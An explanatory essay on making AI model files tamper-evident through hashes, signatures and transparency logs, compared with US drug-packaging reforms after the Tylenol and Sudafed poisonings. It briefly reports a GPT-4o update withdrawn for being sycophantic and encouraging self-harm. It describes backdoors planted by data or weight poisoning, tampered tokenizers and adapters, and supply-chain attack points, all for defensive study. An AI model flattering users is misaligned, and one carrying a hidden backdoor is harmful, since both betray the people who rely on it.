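# Tamper evidence for AI model weights and outputs: lessons from product tampering reforms

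## How an AI model reaches its users and where it can be altered

Tamper evidence is a sign that someone has interfered with an object, such as a broken wax seal on a letter or a popped-up lid on a jam jar. Providing it for an artificial intelligence (AI) model means arranging the model's files, and the records that travel with them, so that a hidden change leaves a sign an inspector should notice. The best-known reform of this kind followed the deaths of seven people from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, after which US regulators required medicine packages to show whether someone had opened them. An intact seal lets the buyer see that nobody opened the package between the factory and the shop. Similarly, a digital signature lets users check that nobody changed a model's files as they passed from the developer through websites and strangers' computers.

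A tamper-evident object shows when it has been changed, while a tamper-resistant one is hard to change, whether or not a change would show. A strip of paper glued over an envelope flap is tamper-evident but offers almost no resistance. A bank vault resists tampering very well, but its door looks the same after a thief with the combination swaps one document for another.

Tamper resistance offers limited protection when anyone may download a model's files, because whoever holds the files can change them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use "tamper-resistant" for training methods that make a model's safeguards harder to remove, and they accept that enough further training will undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper evidence matters when an altered copy reaches someone who takes it for the original. It doesn't matter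 when a user retrains a private copy, because nobody is deceived. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI Integrity*, where they define a system as having integrity if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications".

### From training data to an answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. These numbers come from training rather than being written by hand.

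A developer building an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, first collects text, mostly from the web. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, far more than any staff could read.

Training starts from random weights. The software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. It then goes through shorter rounds of training on smaller and better data, starting with examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the software adjusts the weights to make answers that human raters prefer more likely. Each round brings in new data, often from new people, and ends with a different set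 of weights.

The developer now signs the release, which produces a short value that others can use to check the files later. The developer then uploads everything to a model hub, a website where people download models. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026).

An uploaded model is a whole folder of files. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) lists configuration files, tokenizer files, custom code, datasets and deployment instructions alongside the weights. Some of these are inert data and others are programs. The tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a tampered tokenizer can split a dangerous string differently. The same survey describes malicious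 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Checking only the main weights file would miss both kinds of tampering.

People who run models on their own machines typically download a version that someone else has quantized, rather than the files that the developer signed (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). Quantizing a model makes it smaller by storing it with fewer bits per weight. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai studied 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. These repositories came from 61 publishers.

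Finally, the user's software reads the configuration, builds the model's structure in memory and fills in the weights. Some file formats are dangerous at this step. For example, a file in Python's pickle format can run any code its author put in it while it is being loaded. Once loaded, the model takes in prompts and produces answers one token at a time. The answers then go into documents and other programs, separately from the model.

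### Models that stay on the developer's servers

Other developers never release their weights. They run the model on their own servers and let customers reach it through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer. Data collection and training look much the same as for an open model. Conversion and loading still happen, but inside one company, and the customer has no file to check.

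Casper and colleagues explain that this arrangement lets a developer withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall copies that others already hold. Open models also tend to go through more rounds of modification and redistribution, often across several countries. This gives any single participant more chances to slip in harmful behaviour and makes responsibility harder to trace.

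However, central control makes tampering harder for customers to detect. A company with this control, or an intruder with the same access, can replace a model for every customer overnight without any of them seeing a file change. Someone with a downloaded copy can at least check whether it has changed from one day to the next.

### Why reading the weights does not help

A person could not tell that a model had been tampered with just by reading its weights. A row in the original file might contain 0.0132, −0.0471, 0.0088, while the same row in a tampered copy contains 0.0131, −0.0471, 0.0090 (these numbers are made up). Nothing in either row shows which one was altered. Ordinary training also moves weights by small amounts, and no single weight has a meaning that a reader could look up, because the model's behaviour comes from multiplying and adding enormous numbers of them together. There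 are also too many weights to read. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 405 billion, and a person reading one per second without stopping would need nearly 13,000 years.

Conventional software is easier to inspect than an AI model because programmers write explicit instructions, and a security tool can flag a suspicious instruction. A model learns its behaviour from data, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attack through the data can therefore leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

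That attack is called data poisoning. The attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns, often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. NIST traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 experiment on software that sorts images into classes. The experimenters added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then put any image with the patch into it. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd phrase and the hidden behaviour might be writing insecure code.

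Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models are many times bigger, so the figure may not hold for them. If it does, a developer who checks training data by sampling becomes less likely to find the malicious documents as the dataset grows.

Instead of poisoning the training data, an attacker who can reach the finished weights may change them directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. Either method can leave a file with the same size and format as the original and plausible weight values. A well-made backdoor also passes ordinary testing because the testers do not happen to use the input that triggers it.

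### Hashes and signatures

A computer can detect a change that no reader would see, but it needs something to compare the file with. This is usually a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file.

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. A file that contains only the character 0, which a computer stores as the eight bits 00110000, has a hash that begins 5feceb66. Flipping the last bit changes the character to 1, and the new file's hash begins 6b86b273. The two hashes have no visible relation to each other. Flipping one bit among the trillions in a model file likewise produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

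The calculation doesn't take long. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a large server, hashing the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B took about one second, and hashing the 2.3 terabytes in the repository of the 405B version took 32 minutes.

However, a hash mismatch shows only that the file differs from the one the developer hashed. It does not show where the difference is, how large it is or whether it is harmful. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash as completely as planting a backdoor does.

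If the developer posts a bare hash on the same page as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the hash and that the holder of the private key made it. If an intruder alters the file, its hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. The intruder cannot make a new signature in the developer's name without the private key.

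A signature doesn't stop an intruder from altering the file, so it makes a model tamper-evident but no more tamper-resistant. Meiklejohn and colleagues defend this focus on detection because it seems more achievable to them than prevention. They consider preventing attacks on models by technical means difficult and perhaps impossible, since many of the attacks rely on old problems, such as malware and social engineering, that security researchers have never solved.

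Tampering can be detected only if someone carries out the check. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in at least one project. When they analysed the recurring ways in which developers' code used the models, they found no step that verified where a model had come from. The sample is skewed because it leaves out companies that keep their code private, and a scanner's flag indicates a risk but does not prove an attack. But a signature on the model would have made no difference to those projects unless the loading software had checked it automatically.

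### The map of attack points

Software engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software on its way from programmer to user, describes a series of points where an attacker can get in. Meiklejohn and colleagues apply the same scheme to open models. They treat training code as the source code and training data as one of the dependencies, the outside material that a product builds on. Training corresponds to the build, the step in which a computer turns source code into a finished program, and the trained model corresponds to the program.

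The cases in the table come from a paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues. Their letters match the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

| Point | What the attacker does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A–C: source | Changes the training code, breaks into the place where the developer keeps it, or gets the developer to train from an altered copy | None given |
| D: dependencies | Poisons the training data, or tampers with a pre-trained model or software library that the developer uses | Attacks on PyTorch, a popular training framework, some of them through its own dependencies |
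| E: training | Interferes with the training run | ByteDance dismissed an intern for this, according to press reports of October 2024 |
| F: upload | Uploads an altered model in the developer's place | Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens |
| G: hub | Alters files on the hub itself | None given, though a malicious insider could do it easily |
| H: user | Gets a user to pick a harmful model | Accounts posing as well-known organisations; more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face |

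The dismissal at ByteDance and the malware on Hugging Face carry more weight than the leaked tokens because they were actual incidents. The leak made tampering possible but does not show that any occurred. An attacker could have used the tokens to upload models under other people's names, and because some maintainers can edit hundreds of models, a single token might have exposed many of them.

The map has no letter for conversion, although most people who run models at home depend on it. The simplest way to include it is to go through the map twice. When someone quantizes a model, the developer's signed release is a dependency (D), the conversion takes the place of training (E), and they upload the smaller file to the hub (F) under a new name. Every weak point from the first pass recurs, with a different person responsible. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention attacks on services that convert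 models into safer file formats, so a conversion meant to protect users can also expose them to attack.

### What a signature settles

Someone about to load a model might reasonably ask three things:

1. Has the file changed since someone signed it?
2. Who signed it?
3. Was it sound when they signed it?

A signature alone answers only the first two.

A signature check identifies only the key that made the signature. If a thief steals the developer's private key, the thief's signatures will pass. An impostor can also pass the check by opening an account under a name close to Meta's and signing a poisoned model with their own valid key. Users therefore have to know in advance whose signature to expect and notice when it is someone else's.

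A signature check can reveal tampering after signing, which is any change to the model's files once the publisher has signed them. If the tampering happens before signing, the publisher signs the altered model, knowingly or not, and the check succeeds because the files are exactly the ones the publisher signed.

Two software attacks listed by SLSA show that a signature made at the end of a build can expose a file substituted later, but not tampering during the build. Attackers who broke into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. A signature made at the end of such a build covers the malicious code too. At Codecov, another software company, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the online storage from which users downloaded directly. That file did not come from the company's own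 build, so a user who compared it with a signed original would have found a mismatch.

Points A to E on the map for models come before signing, so a signature check would not reveal tampering there. The check can reveal tampering at F and G, which come after signing, as long as the attacker does not have the key. At H, whether the check helps depends on the trick, since a look-alike model may carry a valid signature from the wrong person.

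*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance published in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, recommends hashes and signatures for both data and models. It adds that these checks verify a file only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who built a model-signing tool and want hubs to adopt it, write that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does or how its developer made it.

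Whether a change comes before or after signing also depends on which signature is meant. If a dishonest converter plants a backdoor while quantizing a model, the change comes after the developer's signature but before the converter's own. Liu and Tsai observe that the converter can validly sign the backdoored file, and the signature will correctly show where the file came from. The developer's signature cannot expose the backdoor either, because an honest conversion would also have changed the hash.

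## What the product tampering reforms required and what they achieved

The medicine rules of the 1980s and 1990s dealt with a simpler problem than a dishonest converter. The Tylenol capsules were safe when they left the factory, and someone put cyanide in them after they reached the shops. The equivalent for a model is tampering after it has been signed.

### Three rules in sixteen years

Seven people in the Chicago area died in the autumn of 1982 after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol. The package met every US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirement of the time but was not designed to show tampering, according to the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994). While the manufacturer recalled the product nationwide, the agency worked out packaging recommendations with industry experts. It published its first rule on 5 November 1982, less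 than six weeks after the first death. The rule required most medicines sold without a prescription to come in a package that would show a breach, but exempted skin products, toothpastes, insulin and throat lozenges. Its last requirements took effect in February 1984.

Three more people died in 1986. Like the Chicago victims, they had taken two-piece hard gelatin capsules, whose halves slide together around the medicine. By then every known death from a contaminated over-the-counter medicine had involved this kind of capsule. In February 1989 the FDA therefore told manufacturers to package such capsules with two protective features, such as a printed band around the cap and a foil seal across the mouth of the bottle. Capsules that were themselves sealed shut needed only one.

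In February 1991 two people died from poisoned Sudafed, a decongestant sold in the same kind of capsule. The FDA proposed a third rule in January 1994 and made it final in November 1998. The rule required manufacturers to seal every two-piece hard capsule sold over the counter and put it in a package with at least one tamper-evident feature. Each later rule followed deaths that the previous one had failed to prevent, and each moved protection closer to the medicine, from one package feature to two, and then to the capsule itself.

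### What the regulation requires

The tamper-evident packaging rules for over-the-counter human drugs are now in section 211.132 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under paragraph (a), a product without the required package or label is legally considered adulterated, misbranded or both, even if nobody has tampered with it.

Paragraph (b) defines a tamper-evident package as one with at least one indicator or barrier whose damage or absence can "reasonably be expected" to give consumers a visible sign of tampering. A package that opens easily can still pass if a buyer could see that it had been tampered with. The requirement applies only to products that the public can reach while they are on sale.

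A seal is of little use if a tamperer can buy a replacement, so the package must either be "distinctive by design", meaning that nobody could duplicate it with commonly available materials or processes, or carry an identifying mark such as a pattern or logo. The FDA's enforcement guide, *CPG Sec. 450.500 Tamper-Resistant Packaging Requirements* (1992), withdrew approval from plain tinted bands and wrappers because the public might be able to get the same material. It also ruled out ordinary tape seals and glued cartons, and it rejected one type of shrink seal because too many people knew how to remove and replace it. A digital signature meets the distinctiveness requirement much better than printed plastic does, because making one requires the private key.

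The seal also has to stay intact through reasonable handling in the factory, in transit and on the shelf. Otherwise shoppers would keep finding broken seals on sound products and learn to ignore the damage. Model signatures meet this requirement less well, since even a harmless change of format breaks them.

Paragraph (c) requires the label to name every tamper-evident feature and any capsule seal, and to mention the feature's identifying mark if it has one. The regulation's example for a bottle with a shrink band is "For your protection, this bottle has an imprinted seal around the neck."

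This statement must be placed where it will remain intact if the seal is broken or missing. Otherwise a tamperer could remove the seal, and a buyer who had never seen the product would think the bare bottle was normal. The FDA guide therefore rejects statements on bottle caps that a tamperer could easily swap, and statements that appear only on the leaflet inside. If the protection is on an outer carton, and the bottle could pass for a complete product without the carton, the bottle must carry a notice that it belongs in one.

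A user who finds no signature on a model likewise cannot tell whether the developer never signed it or an attacker deleted the signature, unless the developer has announced the signature somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

The remaining paragraphs are mostly administrative. A manufacturer can petition for an exemption by explaining why compliance is unnecessary or impossible and what it will do instead. The separate rules on child-resistant packaging continue to apply.

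### The Sudafed poisonings

On 2, 9 and 17 February 1991, three people in western Washington state developed acute cyanide poisoning after taking Sudafed 12-Hour capsules, and two of them died, as recorded in the CDC's *Cyanide Poisonings Associated with Over-the-Counter Medication* (1991), a report from the federal Centers for Disease Control. Someone had replaced genuine capsules with counterfeits. The FDA called the work crude and listed the signs:

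| What a buyer could compare | Genuine Sudafed | Poisoned pack |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule size | Smaller | Larger |
| Marking on the capsule | Company logo and the name "Sudafed" | None |
| Seal on the capsule | Blue gelatin band | No band |
| Contents of the capsule | White granules | Yellowish powder |
| Foil backing of the blister card | Intact | Cut |
| Lot numbers | Same on card and carton | Different on card and carton |

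The package met the FDA's standard and worked as the standard required, showing many conspicuous signs of tampering, but three people still swallowed the capsules.

Every sign in the table was on the capsules or the blister card, so a buyer could not have seen any of them before opening the carton. Most were recognizable only to someone who knew the genuine product. A first-time buyer had no reason to expect a blue band or a smaller capsule. A buyer could notice the cut foil and the mismatched lot numbers without knowing the product, but few people compare lot numbers before taking a cold remedy.

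The victims were poisoned before any public warning. Officials revealed their investigation on 2 March, and the next day, a month after the first poisoning, the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, recalled about a million packages, as the Associated Press reported in the Roanoke Times' *Poisonings Prompt Recall of Medicine* (1991). The FDA then examined 124,000 capsules from shop shelves in about a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide Found in Recalled Sudafed Pill, FBI Confirms*. The inspectors knew what a real capsule looked like, so they could presumably make some use of signs of tampering that had not alerted the victims.

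*CDC Calls for Capsule Safety Study* (Roanoke Times, 1991) reported that by mid-March the CDC wanted the country to re-evaluate its precautions against medicine tampering. The FDA set up a task force.

### From "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident"

Until 1998 the regulations used the word "tamper-resistant", although their test had always been whether tampering would show. In the final version of the third rule, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), the FDA argued that the old word draws attention to the package and can imply that it is hard to get into. Some common features are easy to breach but difficult to breach without leaving a mark, and the mark protects only a person who notices it. The agency meant "tamper-evident" to remind buyers that they had to look for signs of tampering.

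The FDA did not require manufacturers to use the new term. They could use any accurate wording that emphasized the buyer's role, as long as it did not suggest that a package was tamper-resistant or tamper-proof.

Most commenters supported the change, but fourteen comments added that it would achieve little without a public education campaign. Opponents doubted that shoppers would notice the new word or understand the distinction. The agency accepted that people who never read labels might miss the change, but replied that a label should still be truthful about how much protection the package gives. In August 2026, the old term, "tamper-resistant", still appeared once in paragraph (a) of the Code of Federal Regulations section and in the title of the enforcement guide.

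### The arguments over the 1998 rule

The proposal drew 43 comments, mostly from the general public. Four commenters argued that sealed capsules would give people a false sense of security. The FDA answered that the sense of security would be partly justified, because sealed capsules would be harder to open without leaving a trace.

Two other comments predicted that nobody would notice a broken capsule seal. The agency disagreed, saying that damage to the medicine itself might be easier to notice than a missing wrapper or inner seal. The Sudafed case counts against this reply, because the victims took counterfeit capsules that plainly lacked the seal already used on the genuine ones.

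The FDA's better argument was that sealing the last few unsealed capsule products would also protect buyers of the sealed ones. Two comments had said that the rule would bring little benefit because manufacturers already sealed most of these capsules, and the FDA itself had put the share at 75 to 90 percent in 1994. The agency replied that a tamperer who can't open a sealed capsule cleanly can fill an unsealed one that looks similar and put it in the sealed product's package.

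This argument is sound, but the rule applied only to over-the-counter drugs. In response to a comment about the cost to makers of vitamins and other supplements, the FDA said the rule did not cover those products. Unsealed supplement capsules could therefore stay on sale in the same shops as sealed drugs. Unsigned models create a similar gap, because an altered model without a signature does not stand out as long as many legitimate models also lack one.

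One commenter accused the FDA of moving the burden of preventing tampering from the industry to "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The agency replied that some manufacturers would have to buy sealing machines, but maintained that nobody can make a tamper-proof package, so buyers "must take some responsibility for protecting themselves". It declined to require packages that actually resisted tampering, because elderly and disabled people would struggle to open them and might go without the medicine.

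Some people wanted over-the-counter capsules banned, or at least moved behind the pharmacy counter. The FDA was already considering a ban in the week of the Sudafed recall, according to a March 1991 Deseret News editorial, *Should the government ban the sale of over-the-counter drugs in capsule form?* The agency eventually decided against a ban because people might think it had ended the threat and stop checking other products, and because capsules are useful. Many patients find them easier to swallow, some ingredients do not survive being pressed into tablets, and slow-release medicines often depend on them.

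The second reason is stronger. All the known deaths had involved capsules, so a ban might well have made the public safer even if people then grew careless about tablets. The FDA was in effect accepting some risk to keep a useful product on open shelves.

#### The performance standard that the FDA dropped

In 1994 the FDA suggested a more ambitious idea, a performance standard based on the probability that a consumer would detect tampering with a given package. Testers would show people altered packages and count how many recognised the signs within a set time. If a product sold mainly to one group, such as the elderly, the testers would recruit from that group. The agency thought such a standard would be difficult but possible to develop.

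Three comments supported the proposal and two opposed it. One supporter complained that the FDA's existing way of judging packages was not objective. The FDA rejected the proposal in 1998, saying that a general requirement left manufacturers free to invent better seals, while measurable standards might mean ranking the available technologies too early.

That left a gap in the rule. *Tamper evidence revisited*, a trade article in Packaging World, points to uncertainty over who should judge whether a system provides visible evidence. A manufacturer can comply by fitting a feature that looks adequate to experts, without finding out whether customers notice when it is broken. The agency also had little evidence that the flexibility it was defending had produced new ideas. In 1994 it remarked that few new technologies had appeared since 1982.

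### What it cost

The FDA estimated that the 1998 rule would have a one-time cost of $15.5 million. This included $5.5 million for machines to seal 22 unsealed products, at $250,000 per machine. The agency had first counted 12 such products but corrected the figure after a commenter objected.

Correcting the labels cost $10 million, nearly twice as much as sealing the capsules. About 9,300 of some 62,000 product versions still used the old term, and the FDA expected manufacturers to reprint roughly 7,450 of those labels sooner than they otherwise would have. Each new label would cost about $2,500 for a branded drug and $850 for a store-brand one.

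The FDA did not estimate how many lives the requirements would save, because it thought a precise prediction was impossible. It judged the requirements' costs low for the protection that people could reasonably expect. It also considered video surveillance of shop shelves, holographic labels and bolder warnings, but concluded that they would raise awareness too little to justify their cost.

### Punishing the tamperer

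The packaging rules bind manufacturers, but Congress also targeted tamperers with the Federal Anti-Tampering Act of 1983. The Act made it a federal crime to tamper with a consumer product, its label or its container with reckless disregard for the danger to others. A tamperer who causes a death can go to prison for life. The Act also covers threats and false reports of tampering.

In May 1988, Stella Nickell became the first person convicted under the Act for a fatal tampering. She had put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Excedrin, killing her husband and a stranger, Sue Snow, in June 1986. She stood to collect more life insurance if her husband's death counted as an accident. The court sentenced her to 90 years in prison.

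The seals did not help expose the crime. Excedrin bottles at the time had foil across the mouth and plastic wrap around the lid. Doctors attributed the death of Nickell's husband to emphysema, and the poisoning was discovered only because an assistant medical examiner smelled bitter almonds during Snow's autopsy. Investigators then identified specks of aquarium algae killer in the capsules, and Nickell's daughter told them that her mother had talked of wanting her husband dead.

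A federal court in Seattle also convicted Joseph Meling over the two Sudafed deaths and the attempted murder of his wife, who survived. Neither the Act nor Nickell's sentence had deterred him. Both cases show that packages had to withstand attackers who had a private motive and could work on them at home, out of shoppers' sight. Nobody has been charged with the Chicago murders. A broken seal shows that someone opened a package, but not who. Handling records, such as those that later drug tracing laws require, can help identify that person.

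### How well people notice a broken seal

The FDA admitted in 1994 that its strategy depended on assumptions about how people buy and take medicines. Packaging researchers had been testing those assumptions since the Tylenol deaths and had found little support for them.

The most detailed of these tests is in Iwaszkiewicz's (1991) master's thesis at Michigan State University, *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*. Iwaszkiewicz showed 96 people three products with five protective features between them: a bottle with a shrink band and a foil seal, a blister card inside a film-wrapped box, and a jar-type lid with a button that pops up when the vacuum is lost. For each feature, 48 people saw an altered version and 48 saw an intact one. They said whether they thought someone had tampered with it, and why, both before and after opening it.

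The first two columns of figures count only people who recognised the altered version for the right reason. The last column counts people who wrongly said an intact version had been tampered with. All the figures are out of 48.

| Feature | Recognised before opening | Recognised after opening | False alarms before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum button | 29 | 40 | 2 |
| Film overwrap | 18 | 25 | 14 |
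| Shrink band | 14 | 41 | 8 |
| Foil seal | 12 | 23 | 2 |
| Blister card | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Even with the best feature, two in five people did not detect tampering before opening the package. The blister card gave no useful warning. Including those who gave a wrong reason, 6 people said the altered card had been tampered with before they opened it, and 7 said the same of an intact one.

Most of the 48 had inspected the blister card carefully, but they concentrated on the foil backing, where earlier tamperers had gone in, and the alteration was elsewhere. Iwaszkiewicz concluded that a new method of tampering could make what the public had learned from past cases useless. He therefore warned against using his figures to rank the five features, since more skilful work on the vacuum button might have made it as ineffective as the blister card. His warning gives some support to the FDA's worry about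 premature rankings. The test was still useful, because it revealed a failure that was not apparent from the approved list of features.

The foil seal results raise doubts about relying on distinctive design. The genuine seal had the words "Safety Seal" printed on it and the altered one did not, but no one gave the missing words as a reason.

Few people used the printed instructions either. Of the 96, only 10 consulted the statement on the bottle with the shrink band, and 11 consulted the one on the film-wrapped box. More people, 33, consulted the instructions for the vacuum button, probably because these surrounded the button.

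Real shoppers would probably do worse than the participants, who knew they were looking for tampering and spent an average of 17 to 23 minutes on the three products, depending on their age group. The results after opening also overstate how much people would notice, because the interviewer had participants pick up and re-examine seals that many had already thrown aside. However, the sample was small and came mostly from around one university town, and one person made all the alterations.

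Two earlier theses from the same university, which Iwaszkiewicz summarises, reported similar findings. John Sneden tested eleven types of package in 1983 and found most of them ineffective at showing their condition. Lisa Hewartson tested eight in 1989. Her participants judged intact packages well but altered ones badly, and when she required a yes or no answer, many mistook ordinary manufacturing flaws for tampering. In a magazine survey that year, 85 percent of consumers said they had checked packages for signs of tampering, but Hewartson's results suggest that such checks often fail to detect it.

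In a later experiment, Laura Bix and colleagues, also at Michigan State, tracked people's eyes as they looked at packages of painkillers. According to Healthcare Packaging's *MSU researchers question OTC warning label effectiveness*, two-thirds of the participants could afterwards recall at least one brand, and 8.2 percent recalled the warning about households with young children. Federal rules require the statement about tamper-evident features to be prominent, but nobody recalled it.

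Models have their greatest advantage over medicine packages in inspection. A program can check a signature in full each time it loads a file, while a person inspecting packages may lose interest or forget what a genuine one looks like. That advantage disappears if the program only displays a warning and leaves a hurried person to decide what it means.

### What the fall in deaths can prove

The FDA's account lists twelve deaths: seven in 1982, three in 1986 and two in 1991. The 1998 rule mentions none after 1991. The agency concluded that the 1982 rule had significantly reduced the risk. The numbers are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it.

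The twelve deaths appear to have come from four separate crimes, which are too few to measure a rate, since one more or one fewer poisoner would change the trend. The FDA gave no figure for the years before 1982, so there is no baseline. The rule also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of shoppers still buying unprotected medicines for comparison. The exempt products can't serve as a comparison because the FDA had exempted them partly for being unlikely targets.

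During the same years, the market also moved away from the vulnerable capsules, which would have reduced poisonings even if packaging had not changed. Many manufacturers switched to caplets, which are solid tablets shaped like capsules. By 1994 the number of over-the-counter products in two-piece hard capsules had "declined dramatically" to fewer than 50, according to the FDA. Burroughs Wellcome planned to replace the recalled Sudafed capsules with tablets after its surveys suggested that 85 percent of customers would buy them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maker to Market Sudafed in Tablets*.

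Publicity may also have affected how often tampering occurred. Hundreds of copycat incidents followed the Chicago murders, and in 1991 a local police chief suggested a link between the Sudafed poisonings and a magazine article about a 1986 case. The FDA worried that its own education campaign might encourage tampering. Some of the later drop in incidents could reflect fading public attention.

From 1984 both tablets and capsules had to come in tamper-evident packages, yet all five of the later deaths involved capsules. Copycats may have chosen capsules because the Chicago poisoner had, and settling the point would require sales figures for the two forms. Still, the pattern suggests that the form of the medicine mattered at least as much as the seal around it. A tablet has no shell to pull apart and refill. For models, the closest equivalent to replacing capsules with tablets is to abandon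 file formats that can run code, such as pickle. Doing so closes off one method of attack whether or not anybody checks a signature.

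## Sign the release

To make later changes to a model detectable, whatever its file format, the publisher must sign every file that the user's software loads. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others developed through an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

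### From a folder of files to a signature

Signing and checking a release takes six steps:

1. The publisher's signing program lists every file in the release folder, including those in subfolders.
2. It computes a hash of each file. To save time, it can split a large file into pieces of 1 gigabyte, hash the pieces in parallel and then hash the list of results.
3. It writes the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest, in a fixed order and layout.
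4. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a small separate file.
5. If the publisher uses the signing service Sigstore, the program also records the signature in a public log and receives proof of the entry.
6. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares each hash with the manifest. The check passes only if everything matches.

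*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the whole manifest rather than one per file. With separate signatures, an attacker could pair the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid. The signed manifest ties the files together, as matching lot numbers tie a Sudafed carton to its blister card, except that a program does the comparing. An attacker can still pass off an entire older release, with its valid signature, as the current one, so users also need to know which version to expect.

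CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and to sign it again when they publish. Users should check the model after downloading it and again just before loading it.

Some of the publicity for signing confuses tamper evidence with tamper resistance. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signed models as "tamper resistant", and CoSAI's subtitle refers to "tamper-proof" records. In a 1998 rule, the FDA told drug manufacturers not to suggest either on their labels. A dishonest hub could alter a signed model and delete the signature, which would fool any user who did not require a signature. Yet CoSAI claims that signing has "completely eliminated" the risk of a hub altering a model.

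### Three ways to hold the key

A signature is useful only if users have good reason to believe that the public key belongs to the publisher. OMS lets publishers sign with a bare key, a certificate or a short-lived key.

With a bare key, the publisher gives out the public key directly. This needs no outside service and works on a network with no internet connection, so it suits a company that moves models between its own teams. It suits public releases less well because the publisher has to get the right public key to every user, and a thief who copies the private key can sign models until users learn to stop trusting the key.

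A certificate is a signed statement from an authority that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Users who trust the authority do not have to obtain each publisher's key separately. The authority can also revoke a certificate if the private key is stolen. Companies that already run a certificate system can use it for models too.

NVIDIA signs its models with a certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download that certificate from the same online service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled the service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, much as an intruder could replace a file and the hash posted beside it. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or obtained it elsewhere, would notice the change.

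Sigstore lets publishers sign a model without having to store a private key. Meiklejohn and colleagues, whose signing tool builds on Sigstore, describe the process. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft, and the software generates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and typically expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest and records the signature in Sigstore's log, Rekor. Users can still check the model years later, because the log entry is evidence that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

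Users then check for an account name instead of a key. To verify one of IBM's Granite models, for instance, the user enters the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the name of the login service. If anyone else signed the model, the check fails.

A thief has very little time to steal the short-lived key, but can target the login account instead. Publishers also depend on the login provider and on Sigstore's central services, although an organisation can run a private copy of Sigstore. Users still have to find out which account is the right one. In a mailing-list post, *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) complained that the newer alternatives to PGP, a long-established signing tool, had given up on the problem of distributing public keys. He was less worried about Sigstore's central log because outsiders can monitor it.

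Sigstore recommends its own method as the default for models. This seems right for public releases, mainly because the method records signatures in a log. A bare key can be just as secure while its owner keeps it safe, but if someone steals it, the owner may never learn what the thief has signed.

### How a log exposes a false signature

A transparency log is useful only if its operator cannot edit it without being detected. Rekor makes edits detectable by using a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash.

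In a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the process to get two hashes, then one, called the root. If the operator alters entry 3, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash computed from it, including the root. Anyone who has kept the old root can tell that something has changed.

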